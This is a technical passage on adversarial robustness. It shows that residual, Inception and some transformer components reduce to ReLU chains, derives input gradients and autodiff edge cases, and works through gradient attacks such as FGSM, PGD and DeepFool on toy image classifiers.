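This takes many more weights, because the bottleneck is meant to keep the middle narrow. A block that goes from 256 channels to 64 and back has 69,632 weights. Its plain version has 320 channels in the middle, 256 of which hold the copy of x. If one stores all the zeros, it has 1,085,440 weights, more than fifteen times as many.

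Copying x through ReLU fails when x can be negative, as in the pre-activation ResNet. He, Zhang and colleagues (2016) introduced this design in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, moving normalisation and ReLU in front of each convolution. Nothing is applied after the addition, so the values on the shortcut keep their signs. Their 1,001-layer version had an error of 4.62% on CIFAR-10.

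Consider the worked block again, without its last ReLU and with x = (−2, 1). The hidden unit has a preactivation of −3 and is off, so the block should return x. A copy through a single ReLU would give (0, 1). The remedy is the split that Bollig uses for max pooling, here applied to every coordinate:

x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

*The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) writes this as a separate network whose first matrix is [I; −I] and whose second is [I, −I]. In the example, the copies are (0, 1) and (2, 0), and their difference is (−2, 1). After the split, both parts are non-negative, so they can pass through further layers with one unit each.

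With s and t for the fixed scale and shift from batch normalisation, applied coordinate by coordinate, the pre-activation block is

x′ = x + W₂ ReLU(W₁ ReLU(s·x + t) + b₁) + b₂

If x and the hidden layer each have C channels, the chain has two ReLU layers with 3C channels each. In both layers, 2C of those channels hold the two parts of x.

Signed values can also be copied with fewer units. Meng and colleagues use PReLU, a variant of ReLU whose slope for negative inputs is a parameter. Setting this slope to 1 makes PReLU the identity function. Another way is to shift the values before applying ReLU. Pixel values are bounded, so no value inside the network falls below some number −c. Then ReLU(x + c) − c = x for every value that can occur, and one unit per coordinate is enough.

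Placing the ReLU just before the addition would avoid the problem, because each block could then add only non-negative amounts and x would never become negative. Kaiming He and colleagues tried this in 2016 with a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, and the error rose from 6.61% to 7.84%.

### The same function, but not the same training

The residual and plain forms of a trained network return the same logits for any given image, so they have the same adversarial examples at the same distances and are equally robust. If ResNets and plain networks differ in robustness, it must be because training leads them to different functions.

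There is good evidence that shortcut connections help deep networks train. A deeper plain network can always match a shallower one by copying its layers and using the remaining ones as identity maps. Yet when He and colleagues trained plain networks on ImageNet in 2015, the 34-layer network had a higher training error than the 18-layer one. It also misclassified more validation images, 28.54% against 27.94%. With shortcuts, the order reversed, with validation errors of 25.03% for 34 layers and 27.88% for 18.

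The equivalence is even closer if the shortcut spans a single convolution. Since x + Wx = (I + W)x, one can add 1 to the centre weights of the kernels concerned, and no extra units are necessary. *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) uses this to show that simplified residual and plain networks can compute exactly the same functions. The residual versions still perform better, and the paper attributes this to training, which ends in a different local minimum of the same landscape. (He and colleagues had written in 2015 that they saw no advantage in a shortcut around a single layer.)

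The operations that a shortcut spans do seem to matter in deep networks. In RepVGG, shortcuts bypass only linear operations, so that each shortcut and the operations it bypasses can be merged into one convolution after training. Meng and colleagues trained a RepVGG and a ResNet, each with 133 layers, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The ResNet reached 79.57% accuracy and the RepVGG only 41.38%.

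More flexible shortcuts can increase a network's error. When He and colleagues put a 1 × 1 convolution on every shortcut of their 110-layer network, the test error on CIFAR-10 rose from 6.61% to 12.22%, and the training error rose too. The network could still compute everything it could before, because each of these convolutions can be set to the identity.

The choice of form also affects the bound that we can prove from the layers. Szegedy and colleagues multiplied one bound per layer to get a bound on how far a network can stretch a small change. In the worked block, W₁ stretches the Euclidean length of a change by at most √2 and W₂ by at most √10. The shortcut passes the change on as it is, so the residual form gives a bound of 1 + √2 × √10 = 5.47. For the plain form, the stacked matrices have bounds of √3 and √11, and their product is 5.74. Both forms compute the same function, but the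 plain form gives a looser bound. In general, if a and b are the bounds for W₁ and W₂, the residual form gives 1 + ab and the plain form gives √((1 + a²)(1 + b²)), which is never smaller and is equal only when a = b.

### Inception modules

An Inception module sends its input through several branches at once. In the original design, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes it, there are four:

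- a 1 × 1 convolution,
- a 1 × 1 convolution followed by a 3 × 3 convolution,
- a 1 × 1 convolution followed by a 5 × 5 convolution,
- 3 × 3 max pooling followed by a 1 × 1 convolution.

Padding keeps all the outputs at the same height and width, and the module concatenates their channels. A ReLU follows every convolution.

Concatenation can be expressed by stacking matrices. If two branches multiply the same input by A and B, the stacked matrix [A; B] produces both results in one vector. In the next layer's matrix, each branch has its own block, and the remaining entries are zero so that the branches do not mix. A branch that has already finished gets identity rows, which carry its result forward. One row per value is enough because the results come out of a ReLU, so they are nonnegative and another ReLU leaves them unchanged.

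A toy module with input x = (2, 1) shows how this works. Its three branches compute

- ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) = 3,
- ReLU(3 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)) = 1,
- max(x₁, x₂) = 2.

For the maximum, we use x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which takes two units. The first layer of the chain is then

matrix [[2, −1], [1, 1], [1, −1], [0, 1]], bias (0, −1, 0, 0)

and it returns (3, 2, 1, 1). The second layer is

matrix [[1, 0, 0, 0], [0, −1, 0, 0], [0, 0, 1, 1]], bias (0, 3, 0)

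and it returns (3, 1, 2), the concatenated output. The first row of this matrix carries the finished branch forward, the second computes the other layer of the longer branch, and the third completes the maximum.

In a real module, the pooling branch needs the most layers and channels. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014) introduced the design with GoogLeNet, an entry in that year's ImageNet competition. GoogLeNet's first module receives 192 channels and returns 256, with 64, 128, 32 and 32 coming from the four branches. Its pooling branch takes the maximum of nine values at every position. Four layers of pairwise maxima can compute this, two along the rows and two along the columns, with two units per channel and position in each layer. The branch's 1 × 1 convolution adds a fifth layer. The other branches finish after one or two layers, and their outputs have to be carried through the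 remaining ones. A module that was two convolutions deep therefore becomes a chain of five layers. The second, third and fourth layers each have 608 channels, of which 384 belong to the pooling branch.

Whether the whole network can be rewritten in the same way as its modules depends on the normalisation. GoogLeNet applies local response normalisation, which is not affine, in its early layers, before the first module. Inception v3, from 2015, uses batch normalisation, which folds into the convolutions. It also replaces some large kernels with sequences of smaller ones and splits some branches again, but this only adds more rows to stack. Inception v3 is the version that Carlini and Wagner attacked, so the exception in their footnote is only a matter of notation, because both networks they name can be rewritten as ordinary ReLU chains.

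### Where exact rewriting ends

ReLU, maxima, additions and affine maps are all continuous piecewise linear functions. Such a function has no jumps and is affine on each of finitely many pieces of its domain. Composing two of these functions gives another, so a chain of affine maps and ReLUs always computes a continuous piecewise linear function. Conversely, Yang and colleagues note that a ReLU network with enough layers can compute any such function exactly.

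An architecture therefore has an exact equivalent among ReLU chains if its logits are a continuous piecewise linear function of the input. A product of two values that both depend on the input generally violates this condition. For instance, if both values equal t, their product is t², which curves everywhere, so no finite number of straight pieces can match it on an interval.

In the computation graph of a chain, every multiplication node has a parameter as one parent, so its output is linear in the other parent. A transformer's graph also has multiplication nodes where both parents depend on the input.

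Approximation is still possible. GELU is curved near zero, and Yang and colleagues use this curvature to multiply:

xy ≈ √(π/2) · (GELU(x + y) − GELU(x) − GELU(y))

The error is at most (|x| + |y|)³/4. For x = y = 0.1, the formula gives 0.00988 instead of 0.01. For x = y = 1, it gives 0.34 instead of 1, so it is accurate only for small inputs. Dividing both inputs by a large constant and multiplying the result by the square of that constant makes the error arbitrarily small on a bounded range, but never zero. A proof about the approximation would have to account for the remaining error before it applied to the original network.

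### Self-attention

A transformer works on a list of vectors z₁, …, zₙ. In a language model each vector stands for a piece of text, and in an image classifier usually for a square patch of the image. The self-attention layer lets these vectors exchange information. It multiplies every vector by three trained matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

qᵢ = W_Q zᵢ, kᵢ = W_K zᵢ, vᵢ = W_V zᵢ

The dot product of query i and key j, divided by the square root of the length of a key, is a score sᵢⱼ. A softmax over j turns the scores for position i into positive weights αᵢⱼ that sum to 1. The output at position i is the weighted average of the values:

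cᵢ = αᵢ₁v₁ + … + αᵢₙvₙ

In attention, the mixing matrix, with entries αᵢⱼ, depends on the input, whereas the matrix that mixes the coordinates in an ordinary layer is fixed once training ends.

Take two positions with vectors of length one, and let all three trained matrices equal 1. For z = (1, 0), position 1 has scores of 1 and 0, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.731 and 0.269. Position 2 has a query of 0, so both its scores are 0 and its weights are equal. The mixing matrix is

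[[0.731, 0.269], [0.5, 0.5]]

and the output is (0.731, 0.5). For z = (2, 0), the scores at position 1 are 4 and 0, and the mixing matrix becomes

[[0.982, 0.018], [0.5, 0.5]]

with output (1.964, 1). If the layer were affine, the first output would be 1.462, because it is 0 for z = (0, 0) and 0.731 for z = (1, 0).

A ReLU network also applies an affine map that depends on the image, since the image determines which units are on. But the network has only finitely many such maps, and each one typically applies to a whole region of images. In the attention example, the first weight for an input (t, 0) is 1/(1 + exp(−t²)), which changes whenever |t| changes.

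Attention can reduce to a fixed matrix in special cases. As Yang and colleagues point out, if W_Q and W_K are zero, all the scores are zero and every position receives the plain average of the values. The layer is then a form of average pooling.

After attention, a shortcut adds zᵢ to cᵢ. Each position then passes through two affine maps with a ReLU or GELU between them, followed by another shortcut. With ReLU, this part can be rewritten in the same way as a ResNet. Layer normalisation, which usually accompanies each shortcut, is not piecewise linear either, but the dot products are the main novelty for robustness proofs. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) describes them as a difficulty that does not arise when verifying classic networks.

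Gradient attacks can still be applied to transformers. Multiplication, the exponential function and division by a positive sum are all differentiable, and layer normalisation is no obstacle either. Li and colleagues include transformers among the networks that fit their definition of a computation graph. If Carlini and Wagner's footnote is read modestly, as a claim only that the attack algorithm needs no change, then it also holds for transformers, which were introduced after they wrote it.

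Text does create an obstacle, but in the input rather than the architecture. A sentence is a sequence of symbols, and a symbol can't be changed slightly the way a pixel can be made slightly brighter. The search for small changes therefore has to start at the vectors that represent the words. Liu and colleagues define robustness this way, allowing each perturbed word vector to move by at most ε. A point near a word's vector may not represent any word, so an adversarial example of this kind may not correspond to a sentence anyone could type.

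### Gates and Tensor Programs

Some architectures multiply activations without attention. A gate computes a factor between 0 and 1 for each coordinate, g(x) = sigmoid(W_g x + b_g), and multiplies another vector by it, coordinate by coordinate. Highway networks, which appeared around the same time as ResNet, use gates to divide the signal between a shortcut and the layers it bypasses:

y = (1 − g(x))·x + g(x)·F(x)

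Here F stands for the bypassed layers. When He and colleagues tried this gating in their 110-layer network, the result depended heavily on the gate's initial bias. With a bias of −6, the gate starts near 0.0025, so almost all of x initially passes along the shortcut. The error was 8.70%, compared with 6.61% for the ordinary shortcut.

Like attention, a gate makes the network smooth but not piecewise linear. Still, gates are more similar to ordinary activation functions than they look. For example, Yang and colleagues approximate GELU as x·sigmoid(1.702x), which multiplies x by a gate computed from x itself.

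Greg Yang's Tensor Programs papers, which began in 2019, define a language broad enough to cover all of this. Its programs combine matrix multiplications with nonlinear functions that act coordinate by coordinate. Unlike σ in the layer formula, such a function may take several vectors at once. It can add two vectors, which gives a shortcut, or multiply them, which gives a gate. Attention and layer normalisation also require averages over the coordinates of a vector, since a dot product is a sum of coordinatewise products. In the first paper, Yang expressed convolutional and recurrent networks, pooling, skip connections, attention and both kinds of normalisation in this language.

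He then proved that if a network expressible in the language has random weights, its outputs for any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution as its layers become infinitely wide. So architectures that look very different share a mathematical description and, in this limit, a type of output distribution. However, the theorem concerns networks before training, so it does not imply that an attack on a trained network will succeed or that its adversarial examples will transfer.

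### Routers and jumps

A gate blends its inputs continuously, whereas a router selects among them. In a mixture-of-experts layer, a small scoring function sends each vector to one or a few of many subnetworks, called experts, and the layer skips the rest. This saves computation, but the output can jump when the order of two scores changes.

The choice itself is easy to express once it has been made. If p is exactly 0 or 1, and x and y lie between 0 and 1, Yang and colleagues select x for p = 1 and y for p = 0 with two ReLUs:

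ReLU(x + p − 1) + ReLU(y − p)

Computing p from the scores is difficult because the comparison has to jump from 0 to 1 at a single point, and a ReLU network is continuous, so it can only replace the jump with a steep ramp. Halfway up the ramp, at p = 0.5, the formula turns x = 0.8 and y = 0.6 into 0.4, which is lower than both.

A layer with a real router still has the jump. For example, a layer might take a single number t as input and have two experts that compute 2t and −t, with scores t and 1 − t. At t = 0.49, the second expert has the higher score and the output is −0.49. At t = 0.51, the first expert has the higher score and the output is 1.02. The derivative is −1 below t = 0.5 and 2 above it, and neither value indicates that the output jumps by 1.5 at that point. Some designs multiply the chosen expert's output by the softmax of its score, which would halve this jump but not remove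 it.

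## The input gradient and how it is computed

A gradient attack uses the derivatives of the logits, or of some score computed from them, with respect to the pixels. For a chain of layers, these derivatives form a product of matrices that can be written directly from the layer formula. Software computes the derivatives with a procedure that works on any computation graph and takes less computation than multiplying out the full matrix product.

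### The Jacobian of a chain

Let h₀ = x. Layer i computes the preactivations aᵢ = Wᵢhᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ and the outputs hᵢ = σ(aᵢ). The last layer has no activation function, so aₙ is the vector of logits.

Now add a small change δ to the image. The first affine map turns it into a change of exactly W₁δ in a₁, since the bias cancels. Each unit then multiplies its share of the change by the slope of σ at its own preactivation. If D₁ is the matrix with these slopes on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, h₁ changes by about D₁W₁δ. Carrying on to the logits gives

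J(x) = Wₙ Dₙ₋₁ Wₙ₋₁ … D₁ W₁

The entry in row j and column i of the Jacobian J(x) is the rate at which logit j changes with pixel i, so the Jacobian of Carlini and Wagner's MNIST network has 10 rows and 784 columns. The biases do not appear in the product, but they affect the slopes. The gradient of the margin against class j is the row of the correct class minus row j.

Multiplying out the matrices gives the derivative of a logit with respect to a pixel as a sum over all paths from the pixel to the logit. Each path contributes the product of the weights and activation slopes along it, so any path through an inactive ReLU contributes zero.

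### The affine map around one image

The slope of a ReLU is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. The record of which units are on at a given input is the activation pattern, and the inputs that share a pattern form a linear region. The matrices Dᵢ do not change within a region, so the whole network is a single affine map there. With one hidden layer, that map is

Z(x) = W₂D₁W₁x + W₂D₁b₁ + b₂

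In the worked network with two pixels, the hidden units compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). At x = (0.6, 0.3) only the first is on, so D₁ = [[1, 0], [0, 0]] and

Z(x) = [[1, −1], [−1, 1]]x + (0, 0.5)

This gives the logits 0.3 and 0.2, as before. The margin of class 1 is 2x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.5, and its gradient is (2, −2). The other three patterns give different maps:

| Units on | Region | Margin of class 1 | Gradient |
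|---|---|---|---|
| First only | x₁ > x₂, x₁ + x₂ < 1 | 2x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.5 | (2, −2) |
| Both | x₁ > x₂, x₁ + x₂ > 1 | 1.5 − 4x₂ | (0, −4) |
| Second only | x₁ < x₂, x₁ + x₂ > 1 | 1.5 − 2x₁ − 2x₂ | (−2, −2) |
| Neither | x₁ < x₂, x₁ + x₂ < 1 | −0.5 | (0, 0) |

We can use the gradient to calculate how far the image is from being misclassified. The image's margin is 0.1, and a change δ alters it by 2δ₁ − 2δ₂. If each pixel may move by up to ε, the attacker lowers the margin most by darkening the first pixel and brightening the second by ε each, which reduces it by 4ε. The classes therefore tie at an L∞ distance of 0.1/4 = 0.025. For L₂, the divisor is the Euclidean length of the gradient, √8, so the distance is about 0.035. *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization* (Farnia, Zhang and Tse, 2018) describes one-step attacks as replacing the loss with its linear approximation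 at the image, then choosing the δ within the budget that has the largest inner product with the gradient. Here both norms lead to the same tie point, (0.575, 0.325), because the gradient's two entries have equal magnitude, and images just beyond that point are misclassified.

The calculation assumes that the activation pattern does not change between the image and the tie. The pattern changes at the lines x₁ = x₂ and x₁ + x₂ = 1. The first line is 0.15 from the image in L∞ and 0.212 in L₂, and the second is 0.05 in L∞ and 0.071 in L₂. Both lines are farther away than the tie, so the tie's distances of 0.025 in L∞ and 0.035 in L₂ are exact.

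At (0.7, 0.29) the same check fails. The pattern and the gradient are the same as before and the margin is 0.32, which would put the tie at an L₂ distance of 0.113. But the line x₁ + x₂ = 1 is only 0.007 away, and on its other side the margin is 1.5 − 4x₂. Raising the second pixel to 0.375, a change of only 0.085, brings the margin to zero, so the nearest error lies outside the region where the gradient at the image applies.

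### Passing one vector back

A margin is a single number, so the attacker needs one combination of the rows of J rather than the whole matrix. Reverse-mode differentiation computes it in two passes. (Backpropagation, the standard method for getting gradients in training, is a special case.)

The forward pass evaluates the network and stores the intermediate values. In the example, these are the preactivations (0.3, −0.1), the hidden values (0.3, 0) and the logits (0.3, 0.2).

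The backward pass starts from the derivatives of the margin with respect to the logits. Since the margin is z₁ − z₂, they are (1, −1). It then takes the layers in reverse order:

1. The second affine map multiplies the vector by the transpose of W₂, giving (2, −2). These are the derivatives of the margin with respect to the hidden values.
2. The ReLU multiplies each entry by the slope at its stored preactivation. The first unit was on and the second off, so the result is (2, 0).
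3. The first affine map multiplies by the transpose of W₁, giving (2·1 + 0·1, 2·(−1) + 0·1) = (2, −2).

The last vector is the input gradient, and it agrees with the one from the affine map.

A different objective changes only the starting vector. If the attacker wants to raise the usual training loss, −log F(x)₁, the starting vector is the loss's gradient with respect to the logits. This equals the vector of class probabilities with 1 subtracted from the correct class's entry, here (−0.475, 0.475). The same three steps then give (−0.95, 0.95), which points in the opposite direction to the margin's gradient. Raising the loss is therefore equivalent to lowering the margin, as it always is with two classes.

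Training uses the same backward pass. The derivative with respect to a weight is the entry that arrives at its unit, multiplied by the stored value that the weight acted on. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) points out that one pass can compute both the weight gradients and the input gradient. An attacker needs only the input gradient, which training discards, and can skip computing the weight gradients.

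Convolutions are also affine maps, so their backward pass multiplies by the transposed matrix. For the kernel (k₁, k₂, k₃), the transpose has the same banded pattern with k₁ and k₃ exchanged, so the backward pass slides the reversed kernel over the gradient vector. For max pooling, the backward pass sends each gradient entry to the position that held the maximum.

### What a gradient costs

Backpropagation takes little computation because it works from the logits back to the image, so each step multiplies a vector by a matrix. Forward-mode differentiation works from the image to the logits and tracks the effect of one input coordinate at a time, so it needs a separate pass for each pixel value. The crudest method, which changes one coordinate slightly and evaluates the network again, needs 268,204 evaluations to compute a single gradient on Inception v3.

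Baur and Strassen published the classical bound on reverse mode in 1983. *Provably Correct Automatic Subdifferentiation for Qualified Programs* (Kakade and Lee, 2018) states it for programs made of additions and multiplications that take one unit of time each. Computing the function and all its partial derivatives takes at most five times as long as computing the function alone, regardless of the number of inputs. The factor of five comes from products such as y = uw. If g is the derivative of the output with respect to y, the backward pass adds gw to the entry for u and gu to the entry for w. These two multiplications and two additions, plus the one multiplication in the forward pass, make five operations.

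For more general programs, Baydin and colleagues cite a factor below 6, and typically between 2 and 3, from the textbook by Griewank and Walther. They also timed gradient computation for a fluid physics formula with 50 variables. Reverse mode took 1.96 times as long as evaluating the formula, forward mode took 7.69 times as long, and numerical differences took 28.63 times as long. The factor for an attacker should also be close to 2, because multiplying by the transpose of W takes as many multiplications as multiplying by W, and the attacker doesn't need the derivatives of the weights.

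These factors apply to one output. The full Jacobian of a classifier with 1,000 classes takes 1,000 backward passes, though they can share one forward pass.

Computing the gradient this way takes memory, which in the worst case grows in proportion to the number of operations. ReLU layers need little storage when an attack doesn't change the weights, because the gradient computation then only needs a record of whether each unit was on. With the layer sizes given earlier, this comes to 50,960 binary values for the MNIST network, plus the position of the maximum in each pooling block.

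### Branches, shortcuts and concatenation

In a general computation graph, one value can feed several operations and so affect the output along several routes. The backward pass adds the derivative contributions from these routes. Baydin and colleagues use the example ln(x₁) + x₁x₂ − sin(x₂) at the point (2, 5). Here x₂ appears in the product, which contributes x₁ = 2, and in the sine term, which contributes −cos(5) ≈ −0.284, so the derivative with respect to x₂ is about 1.716. The algorithm visits the nodes in reverse order, so by the time it reaches a node, it has already added the contributions from every operation that uses that node's value.

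The simplest case is a shortcut, y = x + G(x). The addition passes the incoming vector v unchanged to both x and G(x). The copy at G(x) then goes back through G, so x receives v + J_Gᵀv in total. The Jacobian of the block is I + J_G, where the identity I comes from the shortcut.

The earlier residual block has x = (2, 1), W₁ = [1, −1], W₂ = [−3; 1] and output (0, 2). If we backpropagate the vector (1, 1), the last ReLU passes on (0, 1) because its preactivations were (−1, 2). The shortcut carries (0, 1) to the input. On the other route, W₂ᵀ gives 1, the hidden unit is active, and W₁ᵀ gives (1, −1). The two routes add up to (1, 0), which is correct because the second output here is (x₁ − x₂) + x₂ = x₁. The plain two-layer version of the block gives the same result, with copying units in place of the shortcut.

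The backward pass through a concatenation splits the gradient vector into pieces, one for each branch. The toy Inception module has three branches, which compute ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), ReLU(3 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)) and max(x₁, x₂). Suppose the gradient arriving from the later layers is (1, 2, 1) at x = (2, 1). The first branch turns its 1 into (2, −1), the second turns its 2 into (−2, −2), and the third passes its 1 to the larger input, giving (1, 0). The gradient with respect to the module's input is the sum of these three vectors, (1, −3).

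At each node, the procedure uses only the list of parents, the stored values and a rule for differentiating that one operation, so it needs no knowledge of the network as a whole. *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* (Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues, 2021) describes libraries such as PyTorch and TensorFlow as holding dictionaries of functions with their Jacobians. A new architecture requires additions to the dictionary only for its new operations, with one rule for each. The attack code uses the library to compute the gradient of a score, which is a vector of the same size as the image. This is the technical reason why Carlini and Wagner's footnote holds on its modest reading.

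The procedure also works for programs with loops and branches, because it differentiates only the operations that ran. A router's comparison contributes nothing to the derivative, so the derivative does not reflect the jump.

### Where the derivative does not exist

ReLU has no derivative at zero, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1. Libraries must still return a number there, and according to Bertoin and colleagues, TensorFlow, PyTorch and JAX all return 0. Any number from 0 to 1 would be reasonable for a single ReLU, but when the kinks of several ReLUs cancel, the computed derivative can be wrong.

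Kakade and Lee consider ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). This function equals x, so its derivative is 1 everywhere, but both libraries they tested return 0 at x = 0. The plain version of a pre-activation ResNet uses the same expression to carry signed values. If a value on the shortcut is exactly zero, automatic differentiation can therefore give the plain version and the original different input gradients.

Choosing another slope at zero does not solve the problem. If the library used slope s, the computed derivative of the expression would be 2s, which is correct only for s = ½. But ReLU(ReLU(x)) − ReLU(−x) also equals x, and its computed derivative would be s² + s, which is correct for s ≈ 0.618. Kakade and Lee instead pick a random direction and, at each kink, use the slope on the side the program would reach after a tiny step in that direction. If x moves up from 0 in the original expression, the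 first ReLU is on and the second is off, so the derivative is 1. Under a condition on how the library's functions are written, the method almost surely returns a valid generalised derivative, using at most six times the computation needed to evaluate the function.

Bolte and Pauwels (2020), in *A mathematical model for automatic differentiation in machine learning*, trace the errors to the fact that automatic differentiation operates on programs, and many programs can compute the same function. Their simplest example is

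zero(t) = ReLU(−t) + t − ReLU(t)

which is 0 for every t but has a computed derivative of 1 at t = 0. Adding a multiple of it to a program leaves the function unchanged and shifts the computed derivative at that point by any amount one likes. The program x − zero(x), for example, computes x but reports a slope of 0 at x = 0, and a gradient search that started exactly there would never move.

In *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient methods and deep learning*, Bolte and Pauwels (2019) consider continuous functions that are built from the usual operations and have bounded slopes on bounded sets. They prove that automatic differentiation returns the true gradient of such a function everywhere except on finitely many smooth surfaces of lower dimension than the input space. These surfaces have no volume, so a randomly chosen image lies on one with probability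 zero. The paper also proves that integrating the computed gradient along the straight line from one image to another gives exactly the difference between the function's values at the two ends. For instance, the wrong slope of x − zero(x) at a single point contributes nothing to the integral from −1 to 1.

In ReLU(ReLU(t)), the outer ReLU receives exactly 0 for every negative t. It has no derivative at 0, so the chain rule does not apply there as written. The computed derivative is still correct, because the inner ReLU's derivative is 0 and multiplies whatever value the library returns for the outer one.

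Attacks have further protection. They usually take many steps, so a wrong gradient at one point spoils one step. The attacker also runs the network on the final image to see whether it is misclassified, so an error in the gradient can't produce a false success. The main danger is a start that lies on a kink. Suppose a first convolutional layer has no biases and its kernel covers a black patch of an MNIST digit. The preactivation is exactly 0 and the library reports a slope of 0, although brightening a pixel under a positive weight would switch the unit on. Nonzero biases normally prevent this, as does a little random noise on the starting image. (In 2020 Bolte and Pauwels also proved that stochastic gradient training almost surely avoids ending at false stopping points. Their proof relies on random starting weights and step sizes, and an attack that starts from a given photograph has no such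 randomness unless the attacker adds it.)

Rounding makes exact zeros more common in computer arithmetic than they are in theory. Bertoin and colleagues trained two identical networks on MNIST, one with a slope of 0 at the kink and the other with a slope of 1. The weights stayed identical until iteration 65, when a preactivation was exactly zero, and then diverged. They also drew 1,000 sets of random weights for a network with three hidden layers and compared the gradients under the two conventions. The gradients differed somewhere in the dataset for 40% of the draws in 32-bit arithmetic, all of them in 16-bit and none in 64-bit. These are gradients with respect to the weights, and a draw counted even if the difference appeared only once in all of MNIST, so the risk for an attack on one image is much smaller than 40%. An attacker who suspects a problem can switch to 64-bit arithmetic.

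*On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters* (Lee, Park and Aiken, 2023) proves that, for networks with biases and finite-precision parameters, automatic differentiation computes the correct derivative with respect to the parameters wherever that derivative exists. In a chain, this result carries over to the image, because changing x by δ has the same effect as adding W₁δ to the first bias. The input gradient is therefore W₁ᵀ times the gradient for b₁, and it is correct whenever the gradient for b₁ is correct. Kakade and Lee's example does not contradict the theorem, because once the two ReLUs have their own biases, as in ReLU(x + b) − ReLU(−x + b′), the function has a derivative with respect to x at x = b = b′ = 0 but none with respect to b.

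When arithmetic is rounded, a network's computed gradient can be much less closely tied to the function it computes. Park, Park and Hwang (2026), in *Floating-Point Networks with Automatic Differentiation Can Represent Almost All Floating-Point Functions*, prove that a floating-point network can be built to produce prescribed outputs together with almost any prescribed input gradients, even if the gradients do not match the outputs. This holds for smooth activation functions such as GELU and tanh as well as ReLU, so the mismatch does not depend on kinks in the activation function.

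## Attacks that need only outputs and gradients

A white-box attack uses a network only to evaluate the logits at images the attacker chooses and to compute the input gradient of a scalar built from those logits, such as a margin or a loss. Reverse-mode differentiation computes this gradient for any computation graph, so the attack code does not have to refer to individual layers. Attacks differ in the scalar they use, how they choose each step and how they keep the pixels between 0 and 1.

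### What an attack library requires

In the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source Python library, users put a wrapper around a model before attacking it. According to the library's *art.estimators* page, the basic wrapper has a training function, a prediction function and the shape of one input. White-box attacks also need loss_gradient(x, y), which returns the gradient of the loss with respect to x in the same format as x. Some use class_gradient, which returns the derivatives of each class's output.

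Wrappers for neural networks can also list the names of the hidden layers, but according to the documentation, the toolbox only tries to infer these and doesn't guarantee that the list or its order is right. The PyTorch wrapper has switches that put batch normalisation, dropout and multi-head attention into evaluation mode. The type of layer matters here only because the attacker needs a fixed function.

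Foolbox, another attack library, works in much the same way. Its example script *single attack pytorch resnet18* wraps an 18-layer ResNet and sets the range of pixel values to between 0 and 1. It then passes 16 ImageNet images, their labels and thirteen values of ε to an attack, and reports the remaining accuracy. The wrapper also normalises the network's input using a mean and standard deviation. This normalisation is another affine map before the first layer, and keeping it inside the wrapper means that ε refers to pixel values. One can attack another architecture by substituting the model and, if necessary, these constants.

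### One step, or many steps within a budget

The fast gradient sign method, introduced in 2014 in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, takes a single step. In the targeted form that Carlini and Wagner give, it computes

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇loss_t(x))

where loss_t is the training loss with the target t as the label. Every pixel with a nonzero derivative moves by ε, up or down, whichever lowers the loss. An untargeted attacker instead adds the sign of the gradient of the correct class's loss.

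In the worked network with two pixels, the image (0.6, 0.3) has logits (0.3, 0.2), and the margin of class 1 has the gradient (2, −2). With ε = 0.05, the attack darkens the first pixel and brightens the second:

x′ = (0.6 − 0.05, 0.3 + 0.05) = (0.55, 0.35)

The first hidden unit now computes 0.2. The second still has a preactivation of −0.1 and stays off. The logits are 0.2 and −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3, so the network assigns the input to class 2. The margin has fallen from 0.1 to −0.1, exactly as the gradient predicts, because the step stayed within the linear region.

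Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ − α · sign(∇loss_t(xₖ)))

The projection P moves any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to the edge of the budget, and any pixel outside the range from 0 to 1 back to the edge of that range. Carlini and Wagner describe a version called iterative gradient sign, which they credit to Kurakin and colleagues. PGD usually runs the search several times, each from a random point within the budget.

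Random starts help when the gradient at the original image is zero. At (0.3, 0.35), both hidden units of the worked network are off, the logits are (0, 0.5), and small changes to either pixel don't affect them. A gradient attack that starts there never moves. If ε = 0.16 and the attack starts at (0.4, 0.25) instead, the first unit is on, and following the gradient brightens the first pixel and darkens the second until both reach the limit of the budget. The result is (0.46, 0.19), with logits (0.27, 0.23) and therefore class 1. About 36% of uniformly random starts within this budget turn the first unit on, so a few restarts are normally enough.

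### Searching for the smallest change

Szegedy and colleagues set no budget. They looked for the closest image with the label t, but the condition that the label equal t is hard to optimise, since a label does not change gradually. They therefore minimised

c‖r‖ + loss_t(x + r)

over changes r that keep every pixel between 0 and 1. For this they used L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates the curvature of a function from recent gradients, in a version that respects such bounds. They then repeated the search for different values of the constant c. (They write that they look for the minimum c that works. Since c multiplies the distance, a larger c keeps the image closer to the original, so the closest example should come from the largest c that still changes the label.)

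The result depends heavily on c. Carlini and Wagner use the squared distance when they restate the method. With that distance, the image (0.6, 0.3) and class 2 as the target, the minimum at c = 20 lies exactly at the tie, an L₂ distance of 0.035 from the image. Any larger c leaves the label unchanged. At c = 10 the label changes, but the distance is 0.067, almost twice what is necessary, because the loss keeps falling after the network has switched to class 2.

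DeepFool replaces the search over c with a formula. It treats the network as affine near the current image, so the boundary with each other class j is flat and lies at a distance of |m_j|/‖∇m_j‖, where m_j is the margin against class j. The attack steps to the nearest of these boundaries, with

δ = −m_j ∇m_j / ‖∇m_j‖²

and repeats from there until the label changes. The nearest boundary need not belong to the class with the second-largest logit. A margin of 1 with a gradient of length 2 puts the boundary at 0.5, while a margin of 1.5 with a gradient of length 5 puts it at 0.3.

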